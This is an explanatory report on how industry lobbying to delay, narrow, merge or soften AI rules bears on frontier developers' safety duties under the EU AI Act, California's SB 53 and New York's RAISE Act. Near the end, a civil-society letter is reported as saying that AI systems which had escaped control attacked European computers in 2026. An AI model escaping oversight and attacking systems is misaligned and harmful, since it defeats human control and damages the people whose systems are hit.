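# Lobbying to Simplify AI Regulation and Its Effect on Frontier Developers' Safety Obligations

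## The safety duties of frontier developers and the ways to lighten them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have adopted laws that require these companies to assess, reduce, disclose or report the risk that a model causes severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. AI companies and industry groups have asked governments to simplify, delay or merge such rules, citing the cost of complying. Critics reply that these changes remove safety duties. Many regulators think they can cut procedures without reducing protection. Much of the disagreement depends on which duty people have in mind.

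Suppose that in December 2026 a company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes a new model and wants to sell access to it in Paris, San Francisco and New York. Training the model took 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, the usual measure of the computing used to train a model.

In Paris, a frontier developer is subject to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It must notify the European Commission, write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The developer's safety duties are in Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate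 "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. After release, it must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models.

A frontier developer in San Francisco is subject to California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which works mainly by requiring companies to publish safety information. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company must publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its mitigations, the security of its model weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) and the risks of using the model inside the company. By the day it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises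 its assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out unsupervised, or the model's escape from control.

Other Californian duties continue after release. The company must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may not retaliate against employees working on risk who report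 a catastrophic danger.

The company has no duties in New York until 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect. Its duties will then be much the same as in California, often in the same words, because Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature rewrote the act in early 2026 to match SB 53. The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still differs in places. The company has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It must have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates the model in the state, and it pays a share of the regulator's running costs. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to write further rules, which California's agency lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance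 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out this difference, which could matter more than the others in time.

### Eight parts of a safety obligation

Each of these laws must specify eight things: coverage (who owes the duty), the safety framework, testing, outside checks, incident reporting, conditions on release, penalties and the starting date. Legislators can change one without changing the others, so people can disagree in good faith about whether an amendment weakened the law. The table below shows each part as of December 2026. The EU column includes the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the AI Act.

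| Part | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^25 training operations, plus any the Commission designates | Models above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Detailed framework under the Code, with risk thresholds fixed in advance | Public framework on ten topics, binding on its author | Same ten topics |
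| Testing | Evaluation and adversarial testing, as a direct legal duty | Developer describes its own assessments and publishes summaries | Same as California |
| Outside checks | External evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | Optional; developer discloses the extent | Same as California |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
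| Conditions on release | Developer must mitigate systemic risks; regulator can have a model taken off the market | Transparency report by the day of release | Same report, plus a disclosure statement on file |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Starting date | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

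The company in the example exceeds every threshold. Under both states' laws, a company with the same model but revenue under $500 million would still have to provide a basic transparency report, report incidents and be truthful about risk. However, the clause on fines in both laws names only the larger developers.

The number of models on either side of the thresholds is uncertain. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) put about 33 models above the EU threshold in July 2025 and contrasted that with the 5 to 15 providers the Code's drafters had in mind, though the comparison is loose because one provider can have several models. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, gives a much lower count for May 2026, with three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, based on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. A model's training compute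 doesn't shrink with age, so the two counts must rest on different methods. Developers often don't disclose their models' training compute, and the count of three is probably too low.

EU and state laws differ more on testing than they first appear to. Article 55 requires developers to test their models, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act require them to describe in a framework how they assess dangerous capabilities, do what they described, and publish a summary. In effect, each developer writes its own standard and the state holds it to that standard, so a developer with a vague framework has fewer real obligations than one with a careful framework.

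None of the three jurisdictions requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before its release. New York's disclosure statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but nothing about what the model can do. California restricts release indirectly. A company breaks the law if it releases a model that exceeds the level of danger its own framework allows. It can revise the framework, however, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

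The incident-reporting rules in both states count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers therefore don't have to report a theft under that heading if it hasn't hurt anyone yet. The EU's Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

A 3% penalty on two billion dollars would be 60 million dollars. California caps penalties at one million dollars per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

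### What the Code of Practice does and does not give a developer

EU legislators kept Article 55 broad so that it would not go out of date, which left companies unsure how to comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how. Prović recounts that 13 experts drafted it over eleven months with input from more than a thousand participants, and that the Commission published it in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

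A developer that signs the Code commits to setting risk thresholds in a written framework. At fixed points in development, it tests the model, compares the results with the thresholds, and decides whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop. It sends the AI Office a report when it releases the model or shortly afterwards. It also brings in outside evaluators. According to CSIS, it can skip this step if the model is similar to an existing one that counts as safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified experts. Industry objected to the Code's requirement because the AI Act itself does not require outside evaluation.

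Signing the Code does not give a developer a "presumption of conformity", though people often say it does. The term comes from EU product law and means that the authorities must treat a company as compliant until someone shows otherwise. Under Article 55, a developer may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that the Commission has requested, but only compliance with such a standard carries the presumption. Legislators repeated the point in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), writing that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

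Signing the Code still gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it meets Article 55, and Prović expects closer scrutiny from the regulator in such cases. The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign has the same underlying duties and is equally liable to the 3% fine.

### Frontier models and "high-risk" uses

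The AI Act contains a second set of duties, for "high-risk" systems, that has little to do with frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of such systems, including software that sorts CVs for recruiters and software that scores loan applicants. These duties depend on what a system is for, regardless of the size of the model inside it. A ten-person firm that sells a hiring tool must manage risks, use good training data, provide technical documentation, maintain a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment before sale. Most of these duties do not apply to a frontier developer that only sells general access to its model, though they would if it built and sold its own hiring tool.

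The AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the most powerful general-purpose models and "high-risk" for systems such as recruitment software. Lobbying papers and press reports often conflate the two under "the AI Act". The distinction matters more since July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) explains that it did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's power to enforce those duties began on schedule a week later.

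In the example above, Europe has therefore delayed the AI Act's requirements for the recruiter's software but not for the model. Similarly, an estimate of what a maker of medical devices or hiring tools spends on complying with the AI Act can't be used to work out what Article 55 costs OpenAI.

### Four requests, and what each one cuts

What industry asks of legislators comes down to four requests, and recent legislation has an example of each:

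- Delay a duty. The Omnibus moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, one of the changes that the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes.
- Narrow who owes it. An earlier version of the RAISE Act reached some cheaper "distilled" models, which learn from the output of a larger one; the final version does not.
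- Merge several rules into one. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.
- Soften the duty itself. New York dropped third-party audits and lowered the fines before it settled the RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports.

These are changes that legislators made, and none of them proves by itself that a lobbyist got his way.

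Some changes remove only paperwork. SB 53 allows a developer to include its transparency report in the model card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model. The company writes one less document without giving the public less information. Frameworks can also be combined. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample from an organisation that evaluates frontier models, draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, which suggests that one well-made document could meet much of what both require.

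Merging state and federal incident reporting requires more care. California and New York both let a developer follow a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the state has designated the federal rule as at least substantially equivalent. In both states, a developer that then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law, so the duty remains intact. But New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California does not, so a merger there could leave the state's emergency office unaware of an incident reported to the federal government. The copy requirement takes one sentence of the statute, and omitting it saves the developer only the work of forwarding a file. If the equivalence condition were also removed, so that a weaker or voluntary federal scheme qualified, the merger would reduce protection as well as paperwork.

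The burden of an outside audit is hard to separate from its safety benefit. The developer must pay fees, commit staff time and give access to a valuable secret, but it also gets reviewed by someone who does not work for it. A legislature that drops the audit to remove the burden also removes that reviewer. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who co-chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, objects that companies should not "grade their own homework", as quoted by CSIS. It is unclear how much safety the auditor would have added, since a poor audit adds to the burden but does little for safety.

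Delay is the hardest of the four to judge. A postponed duty protects nobody until it takes effect. But EU legislators justified the Omnibus by pointing to late technical standards and to national authorities that did not yet exist. A duty that companies don't know how to meet and nobody can enforce may not have protected many people either. This argument weakens once the standards are ready, and it doesn't apply to frontier developers, who have had the Code since before their duties began.

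Whether covering fewer developers reduces safety depends on which ones are exempted. Exempting a company whose models pose no severe risk does not reduce safety. But compute and revenue are crude measures of risk, and a small, cheap model can turn out to be dangerous. The European Commission can respond by designating a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, once a year, starting in January 2027.

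### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- Autumn 2023: President Joe Biden issues an executive order on AI safety, and governments meet in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force, with its duties to follow in stages.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
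- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code of Practice.
- 2 August 2025: The EU's duties on general-purpose models begin.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 19 November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus.
- December 2025: President Donald Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
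- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 2026: The White House recommends a federal law that would override state AI laws. Hochul signs the rewritten RAISE Act on the 27th.
- June 2026: A White House order sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models before release.
- 27 July 2026: The Digital Omnibus enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission can start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models.
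- 2 December 2026: A ban that the Omnibus added to the AI Act, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, begins to apply.

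## The industry case for simpler and later rules

Industry groups give six main reasons for lightening or postponing AI rules. They say that duties begin before anyone has written the standards that explain them, that several laws demand the same work in different forms, and that fixed compliance costs hurt small firms most. They also say that rules on models don't reach the people who misuse those models, that strict jurisdictions lose investment, and that paperwork takes staff away from real safety work. Some of these arguments are good when applied to makers of medical devices or hiring software but much weaker when applied to frontier developers. The difference is easy to miss because the same trade associations often represent both kinds of company.

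### Duties that begin before their standards

Harmonised standards turn the AI Act's broad requirements into steps that an engineer can follow, and the ones for high-risk systems are late. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), a position paper from a Brussels trade association for technology companies, noted that the duties were due to start in August 2026, but that the group drafting the standards expected the first of them around mid-2026 and might not finish before December. Companies then need time to build a standard into their products. DIGITALEUROPE therefore proposed that each requirement should apply 12 months after its standard came out. If a standard were published on 2 July 2026, the matching requirement would apply from 2 July 2027.

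By the following February the schedule had slipped again, and DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) projected that several standards would arrive only in late 2026 or 2027. Many governments had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. Euronews (2025) quoted Hanane Taidi of TIC Council, which represents the independent firms that check products against the Act, as saying that those firms can't get their official status until the authorities exist. A company that needed an outside assessment before it could sell its product might therefore have had nowhere to get one, which is the hardest part of the industry's argument to answer.

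The standards are voluntary, as Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, and a company can show compliance in other ways, so the law can apply before they are ready. She considers national governments' delay in setting up enforcement the bigger problem, because the law can't apply without it. DIGITALEUROPE concedes in a footnote that the Act allows other methods, but says they can be more work and that small firms with few regulatory staff rely on standards most.

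That's reasonable, but it's hard to reconcile with another request in the same paper. The industry's main complaint was missing guidance, yet DIGITALEUROPE also wants the EU to abolish the Commission's power to write "common specifications", which are substitute rules for when standards are late. These carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards do. DIGITALEUROPE argues that the power discourages companies from investing in the work on standards.

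The kind of delay industry wanted also changed over time. When the Commission proposed tying the start date to the readiness of standards, the German AI Association (2026) objected that companies could not plan around it, and DIGITALEUROPE now asked for fixed dates.

These arguments for delay concern high-risk systems, but frontier developers faced a similar problem in the summer of 2025. Their duties were a month away and the Code of Practice was still unpublished when, on 3 July, a group of European chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* counts 46 of them, from companies including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, the French model developer. The pause would have covered duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The executives wanted the Commission "to prioritise regulatory quality over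 speed", as quoted in Silicon Canals.

In June, the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance weren't ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). But it then declined to offer a general grace period, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported, and published the Code a week later.

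The Code's publication removed the basis for delaying frontier developers' duties. Developers could fairly complain that they had only about three weeks to study it before those duties began, but the Commission could not enforce them for more than a year. In its 2026 paper, DIGITALEUROPE notes that the duties for general-purpose AI already apply, with a code in place of standards, and the main delay it requests is for the high-risk duties.

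Google and Meta drew different conclusions from the episode. Their requests are public because Germany's lobby register publishes papers that companies send to politicians. Google's *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025) complains about guidance published days before a deadline and asks for a reasonable gap in future. The matching register entry, Google Germany's *Plädoyer für die Vereinfachung bestehender Digitalgesetze auf europäischer Ebene* (2026), shows that the company sent the paper to members of the German parliament in October 2025. None of the paper's five requests on the AI Act would pause the existing safety duties on general-purpose models.

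Meta went much further. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity* asks for a pause of the whole AI Act, including the rules on general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. Meta's German subsidiary sent this two-page paper to Germany's digital ministry in March 2026, according to Facebook Germany's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2026). The rules on general-purpose models had by then applied for more than seven months. Meta said the pause would allow a "competitiveness-driven review" and let companies prepare.

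The second reason, lateness, is weak for Meta, which had read the Code and refused to sign it. Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, had called a draft "unworkable and infeasible". ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quotes him as saying that the final version contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta objected to the content of the rules, and it also wants the Commission to revise the Code, according to Facebook Germany's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026). That is a request to soften the duty and has little to do with lateness. At the end of August 2026, after the Omnibus had become law, Facebook Germany (2026) still listed a pause of the AI Act among its aims.

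### The same work under several laws

Suppose a start-up sells software that scores loan applicants. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can require an assessment of the risks to people whose data the software processes, and the AI Act can require another of the risks to people's fundamental rights. European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a submission for start-ups, says the two assessments largely overlap. A security failure could also require separate reports under the AI Act and two cybersecurity laws, each with its own definitions, deadlines and authorities. The Forum wants one combined assessment, one compliance file and one reporting channel. Larger companies have the same complaint, and CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Simplification Efforts* (2025) calls some EU technology rules "outright contradictory".

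Whether these requests to merge rules would preserve protection depends on the details. DIGITALEUROPE would replace the fundamental-rights assessment with the data protection one, although it acknowledges that the first covers the whole AI system and the second only personal data. Some harms would then no longer be assessed. The Forum's combined assessment would keep both sets of questions, and DIGITALEUROPE says it would accept something similar as a second-best solution.

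A frontier developer that sells general access to its model doesn't have to carry out the fundamental-rights assessment. It faces some overlap in reporting, since a break-in at its offices could require both a report under the Code and a notice to a data protection authority. A single reporting channel would save it work without reducing safety if every authority that needs the report still received it.

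In the United States, the industry's complaint is about differing state laws. *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, from the internet trade group NetChoice, warns of a "growing patchwork". In the letter, Hedger (2025), the group's director of policy, urged the governor to encourage a federal approach instead. New York has since met part of this objection by matching its act to California's SB 53, and the remaining differences are little more than a nuisance for a frontier developer. NetChoice would presumably answer that a third state could still write different rules.

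DIGITALEUROPE wants to delete the power of national authorities and the Commission to see a company's source code in certain cases. The provision on the Commission's power covers general-purpose models. DIGITALEUROPE presents the deletion as removing unnecessary burden, but it would do more than reduce paperwork. DIGITALEUROPE argues that documents and audits already tell regulators most of what they need, and that authorities can't protect the code from theft. But the company writes the documents, so a regulator who suspects they are wrong needs some way to check. The risk of theft is also smaller than it sounds, because DIGITALEUROPE's own definition of source code excludes the model's weights.

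### Fixed costs and small firms

Much of the cost of compliance hardly depends on a firm's size. A firm has to read the law, pay a lawyer and set up the files before it has sold anything. The European AI Forum says that preparing for the high-risk duties alone can cost tens of thousands of euros. A cost of €50,000 would be 5% of revenue for a start-up with €1 million in revenue, but 0.0025% for a company with €2 billion. The start-up probably has no compliance department, so its founders or engineers do the work. The Forum warns that this burden will concentrate the market among large incumbents.

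Compliance costs are a good reason to exempt small firms or give them simpler procedures, but lobbyists also cite them against frontier safety laws, where the argument is weaker. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page from American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, urged readers to ask for a veto of the RAISE Act and warned of rules that "impose crushing costs on startups". But the bill applied to large companies above set levels of cost and computing (Andrews, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who opposed the bill, put the threshold at $100 million in training costs (*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025). Few companies that can spend that much on one model need protection from legal costs.

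Industry has two answers. Rinehart noted that the bill also covered models built on top of the large ones, which could have caught smaller developers, though the final act no longer reaches the cheaper distilled models. Google opposes a "two-tiered system" because, it argues, friction anywhere in the chain slows everyone, including start-ups that buy access to large models. That is true in principle, but a frontier developer would spread the cost over many customers, so each start-up's share would probably be small.

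The start-up argument therefore supports limiting which companies have duties, and frontier safety laws already apply to few companies. If fixed costs help incumbents, the largest firms need relief least, so the argument doesn't justify reducing their obligations.

Google has a better argument for narrowing, which is that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is out of date. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier, and it misses capable models that developers trained more efficiently. Google would raise it to 10^26.

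By the CSIS count, Google's higher threshold would free about fifteen of eighteen models from the presumption of systemic risk. CSIS probably undercounts the models above that threshold, so the real share would be smaller, but still large. Google also suggests a capability test to catch models that perform as well as larger ones. With both changes, the law might target dangerous models better than it does now. However, Google proposes the higher threshold outright and only asks the EU to study whether the capability test is feasible. If the EU adopted the threshold alone, the Commission would have to designate dangerous models below it one at a time.

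DIGITALEUROPE's 2025 paper also proposes exempting general-purpose models already on the market unless their developers change them substantially. DIGITALEUROPE argues that companies might withdraw an old model rather than pay to make it compliant. It also expects many models to come under the rules anyway as developers update them. The exemption would matter most for a model that stays in wide use without a major update.

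### Rules on models, harm from users

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act because it "lacks a clear policy rationale" (letter quoted in Transformer, *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). The group had argued in a joint letter to legislators that the state should target "specific misuse of AI" and enforce existing laws rather than regulate general-purpose models (R Street Institute, 2025). The AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers, objected that the bill would hold developers liable for uses they cannot control.

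Rinehart gives the fullest version of the argument that laws are wrong to treat the model as the main point of control. Someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon needs dangerous materials, so he thinks governments should control the materials. He argues that training a model to behave well prevents accidents but doesn't stop people who are determined to misuse it, and that companies have therefore turned to safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and live monitoring.

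This argument supports softening frontier developers' duties, or placing none on the model itself. But the developer builds and runs the safeguards that Rinehart prefers. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require a developer to describe its mitigations, wherever they are applied, so a duty on the developer can cover a filter as easily as the model behind it. Control of materials also does not address cyberattacks, or a model that escapes its developer's control without help from a malicious user. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both.

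The AI Alliance has a stronger point about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. Holding the developer responsible for everything that follows would be harsh. But this loss of control also makes the assessment before release more valuable, since it is the developer's last chance to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

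Supporters of the RAISE Act replied that the bill was mild. In a letter to Hochul published by Tech Oversight (2025), parents wrote that it relied on transparency "rather than prescriptive mandates". NetChoice objects even to transparency requirements. Hedger argues that a state can't make a company describe how it reduces the risk of critical harm, because this forces the company to express an opinion and so violates the First Amendment. If courts accepted that argument, most of what California and New York now require would be in doubt.

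### Investment and competition with the US and China

Companies can choose where to build and launch. They argue that a place with stricter rules than others gets new models later and attracts less money and talent. In their July 2025 letter, the chief executives said a pause would send investors "a strong signal" that Europe was serious about competitiveness. Meta's *Call for Evidence* (2025) cites Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who blamed the EU's accumulating digital rules for weakening its economy. In New York, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* warned that companies might hesitate to deploy advanced AI in the state.

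Industry uses this argument for all four requests. Meta has used it to make the unusual request that the AI Office and national regulators be required to enforce the Act "in the spirit of innovation". Every duty would stay in the law, but a company that broke one might face a more lenient regulator.

For frontier developers, the threat to relocate is weak. The AI Act applies to any company that sells its model in the EU, wherever its offices are, so a developer can avoid it only by staying out of a very large market. Delay is a more realistic concern, and Google and Meta emphasise it. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that Kent Walker of Google said the Code risks "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", and that Meta's Kaplan said it would "throttle" both. Google still signed the Code, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Chatham House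 concludes that technology companies may complain but will mostly try to comply.

The evidence on investment is poor on both sides. In November 2025 Google announced a €5.5 billion investment in Germany. Europe.Table's *Digital omnibus* (2025) reported that Google's head for Central Europe presented this as a sign of faith in the country while hoping for less regulation. The rules evidently didn't stop that investment, though it might have been larger without them.

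In a survey by DIGITALEUROPE (2025), only 8% of its member companies felt positive about Europe's direction, down from 30% two years earlier. The question was about Europe in general, so energy prices or trade disputes could explain much of the fall. An interview study, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), found companies broadly positive about the AI Act because one set of rules for all member states gives them common standards and builds public trust. A company can like having a single law and still find its requirements too demanding.

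### Paperwork and safety work

Good safety researchers are scarce, and a safety law could make a model less safe if the few people who understand the model's dangers spend their time on paperwork. Google makes this argument about the GDPR, saying that companies divert resources from serious risks to "tick-box" exercises. Rinehart makes a similar argument about the RAISE Act, saying the bill risked putting compliance ahead of safety. He asks why a developer whose safety measures work should keep records for five years, and why a model that has passed an independent audit should also have to meet a separate test of reasonableness.

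Other versions of the argument are about innovation. The German industry federation BDI says in *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* that digital regulation ties up money and people that could go into research and development. The European AI Forum worries about time lost from product development. These losses are real, but moving an engineer from a new feature to compliance doesn't take anything away from safety work.

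For frontier developers, the argument depends on how much of the required work they would have done anyway. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, said it "will not require many changes" at most AI companies and would mainly stop any of them from gaining by cutting corners. Rinehart used AI models to estimate the extra work for a frontier developer and arrived at roughly one full-time employee in the first year. He thinks the real figure is very uncertain, but if the estimate is close, a company with thousands of staff could hire that person without taking anyone off safety research.

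The industry's argument is strongest as a case for softening or merging particular duties. For example, a second report with the same content as the first wastes a researcher's time. But the dangerous-capability tests that the EU requires are themselves safety work, so a developer that counts the hours spent on them as paperwork is objecting to the duty to test.

### Raposo's case against the rules and the delay

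The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo agrees with industry that the EU overregulates AI, but she thinks the Omnibus was the wrong remedy. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act's main faults are in its design, which a later deadline doesn't fix. For example, the same standards have to work for healthcare, policing and education, though a standard that suits one field may be close to meaningless in another. There are also too few bodies qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. She writes that the Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". The only change she praises is the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent, because the EU identified a specific problem and fixed it.

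She may be too pessimistic about the standards. DIGITALEUROPE estimates that the last of them should appear in 2027, and the Omnibus moved the first high-risk duties to December of that year. The delay will help if the drafters keep to their schedule, though some companies will have less than the 12 months they wanted. It will not fix a standard that is too general to use.

In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to pass the delay as a separate law, arguing that legislators rushing to meet the August deadline would have no time to reform the rules properly. Legislators kept the delay and the reforms together. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July businesses were calling the EU's simplification drive too slow and too complicated, although those complaints covered industries from chemicals to defence as well as AI.

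Raposo argues that complicated rules don't protect people's rights well, because uncertainty favours whoever has the most lawyers, money and time. The Good Lobby, a civil society group on the other side of the debate, makes much the same point. If they're right, frontier developers suffer least from the complexity that industry complains about, and the EU could help small firms by making a duty clearer without weakening it.

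Only one of Raposo's main examples concerns frontier models. She doubts the value of the 10^25 threshold because few companies besides the frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it. But the frontier developers are usually the companies that need to know. The problem is more serious for a firm that retrains someone else's model without knowing how much computing went into the original.

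## The civil society case that lighter rules mean less safety

In November 2026 three nonprofit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet, asking the EU to use the frontier rules it already had. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

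The signatories ask the EU to enforce the AI Act and the Code of Practice in full. The Commission had sent developers requests for information, and the signatories want it to follow up with its stronger powers, including evaluating models, removing them from the market and fining their developers. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, such as their computing use and evaluation results. Finally, they ask the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

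None of these requests would add to developers' duties under the AI Act. But if the regulator never uses its powers, that can lighten the law as much as amending it would. The signatories say the matter became urgent in 2026, when the newest models gained dangerous cyberattack abilities and AI systems that had escaped control attacked European computers.

They also argue that enforcement would benefit European companies. A month earlier, 59 European business leaders and scientists had asked the same heads of government for less regulation. *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (The54, 2026) lists "Simplification over Suffocation" as the first of its five priorities. Both groups could be right about different companies. A firm that buys access to a model benefits if someone has checked it, while Mistral, which trains its own models, might bear some of the cost of those checks.

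### Competition and the legal floor

A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Alex Bores told Transformer that government's job in such a case is to "set a basic floor of safety" that applies to everyone. He said he wrote the RAISE Act because companies had not lived up to the spirit of voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

Suppose two developers each earn 10 from a new model if both test it properly. If one skips the tests and releases early, it earns 12 and the careful one earns 6. If both skip, each earns 8. Each developer earns more by skipping, whatever its rival does, so both skip and earn 8 instead of 10. A penalty of 3 for skipping makes testing the better choice, because a developer that tests then earns 10 rather than 9 if its rival tests, and 6 rather than 5 if its rival skips.

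To deter a violation, the penalty has to be larger than the gain, after allowing for the chance of not getting caught. A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in about $170 million a month. If a head start were worth even 1% of that, it would exceed California's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation.

The floor also has to be the same for everyone, but SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework. The RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it came closer, because it banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the bill left the attorney general to decide which risks were unreasonable, so a company could not have known the standard in advance. The rewritten act has no such ban. Article 55 of the AI Act is now closest to Bores's floor, because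 it requires testing itself.

Sceptics can reply that developers already have good reason to be careful, because unsafe products lose customers. Bores partly agrees. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he compares his bill to New York's cybersecurity rules, which he says "formalized what responsible companies already do". On that view, a legal minimum matters only for companies that would otherwise fall below it, or would start to under pressure. Some AI company employees evidently feel that pressure, as they petitioned the US government in July 2026 to help slow the industry down, according to Euronews' *The people building AI* (2026).

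*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a theoretical paper, also bears on industry's proposal to regulate uses of AI instead of models. It analyses a game in which one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular field. Weak safety standards for the second company alone can make the final product less safe than no regulation, perhaps because the first company leaves the safety work to the second. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance, because each can count on the other's effort. This supports placing duties on the model's developer, but the game includes no rival developers, so it doesn't show that competition erodes safety.

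### Small costs and rare disasters

A company can put the cost of a safety duty in this year's budget, but nobody can point to a disaster that the duty prevented. Critics think this makes legislators too ready to cut such duties. Bores writes that catastrophic failure, not regulation, "is what actually destroys industries".

Rinehart estimated that complying with the RAISE Act would take each frontier developer about one extra employee in the first year. Suppose that person costs $500,000 and a disaster would do $1 billion of damage, which is SB 53's damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. The Act's requirements would then pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of disaster by one in 2,000. For a disaster costing $100 billion, a reduction of one in 200,000 would be enough.

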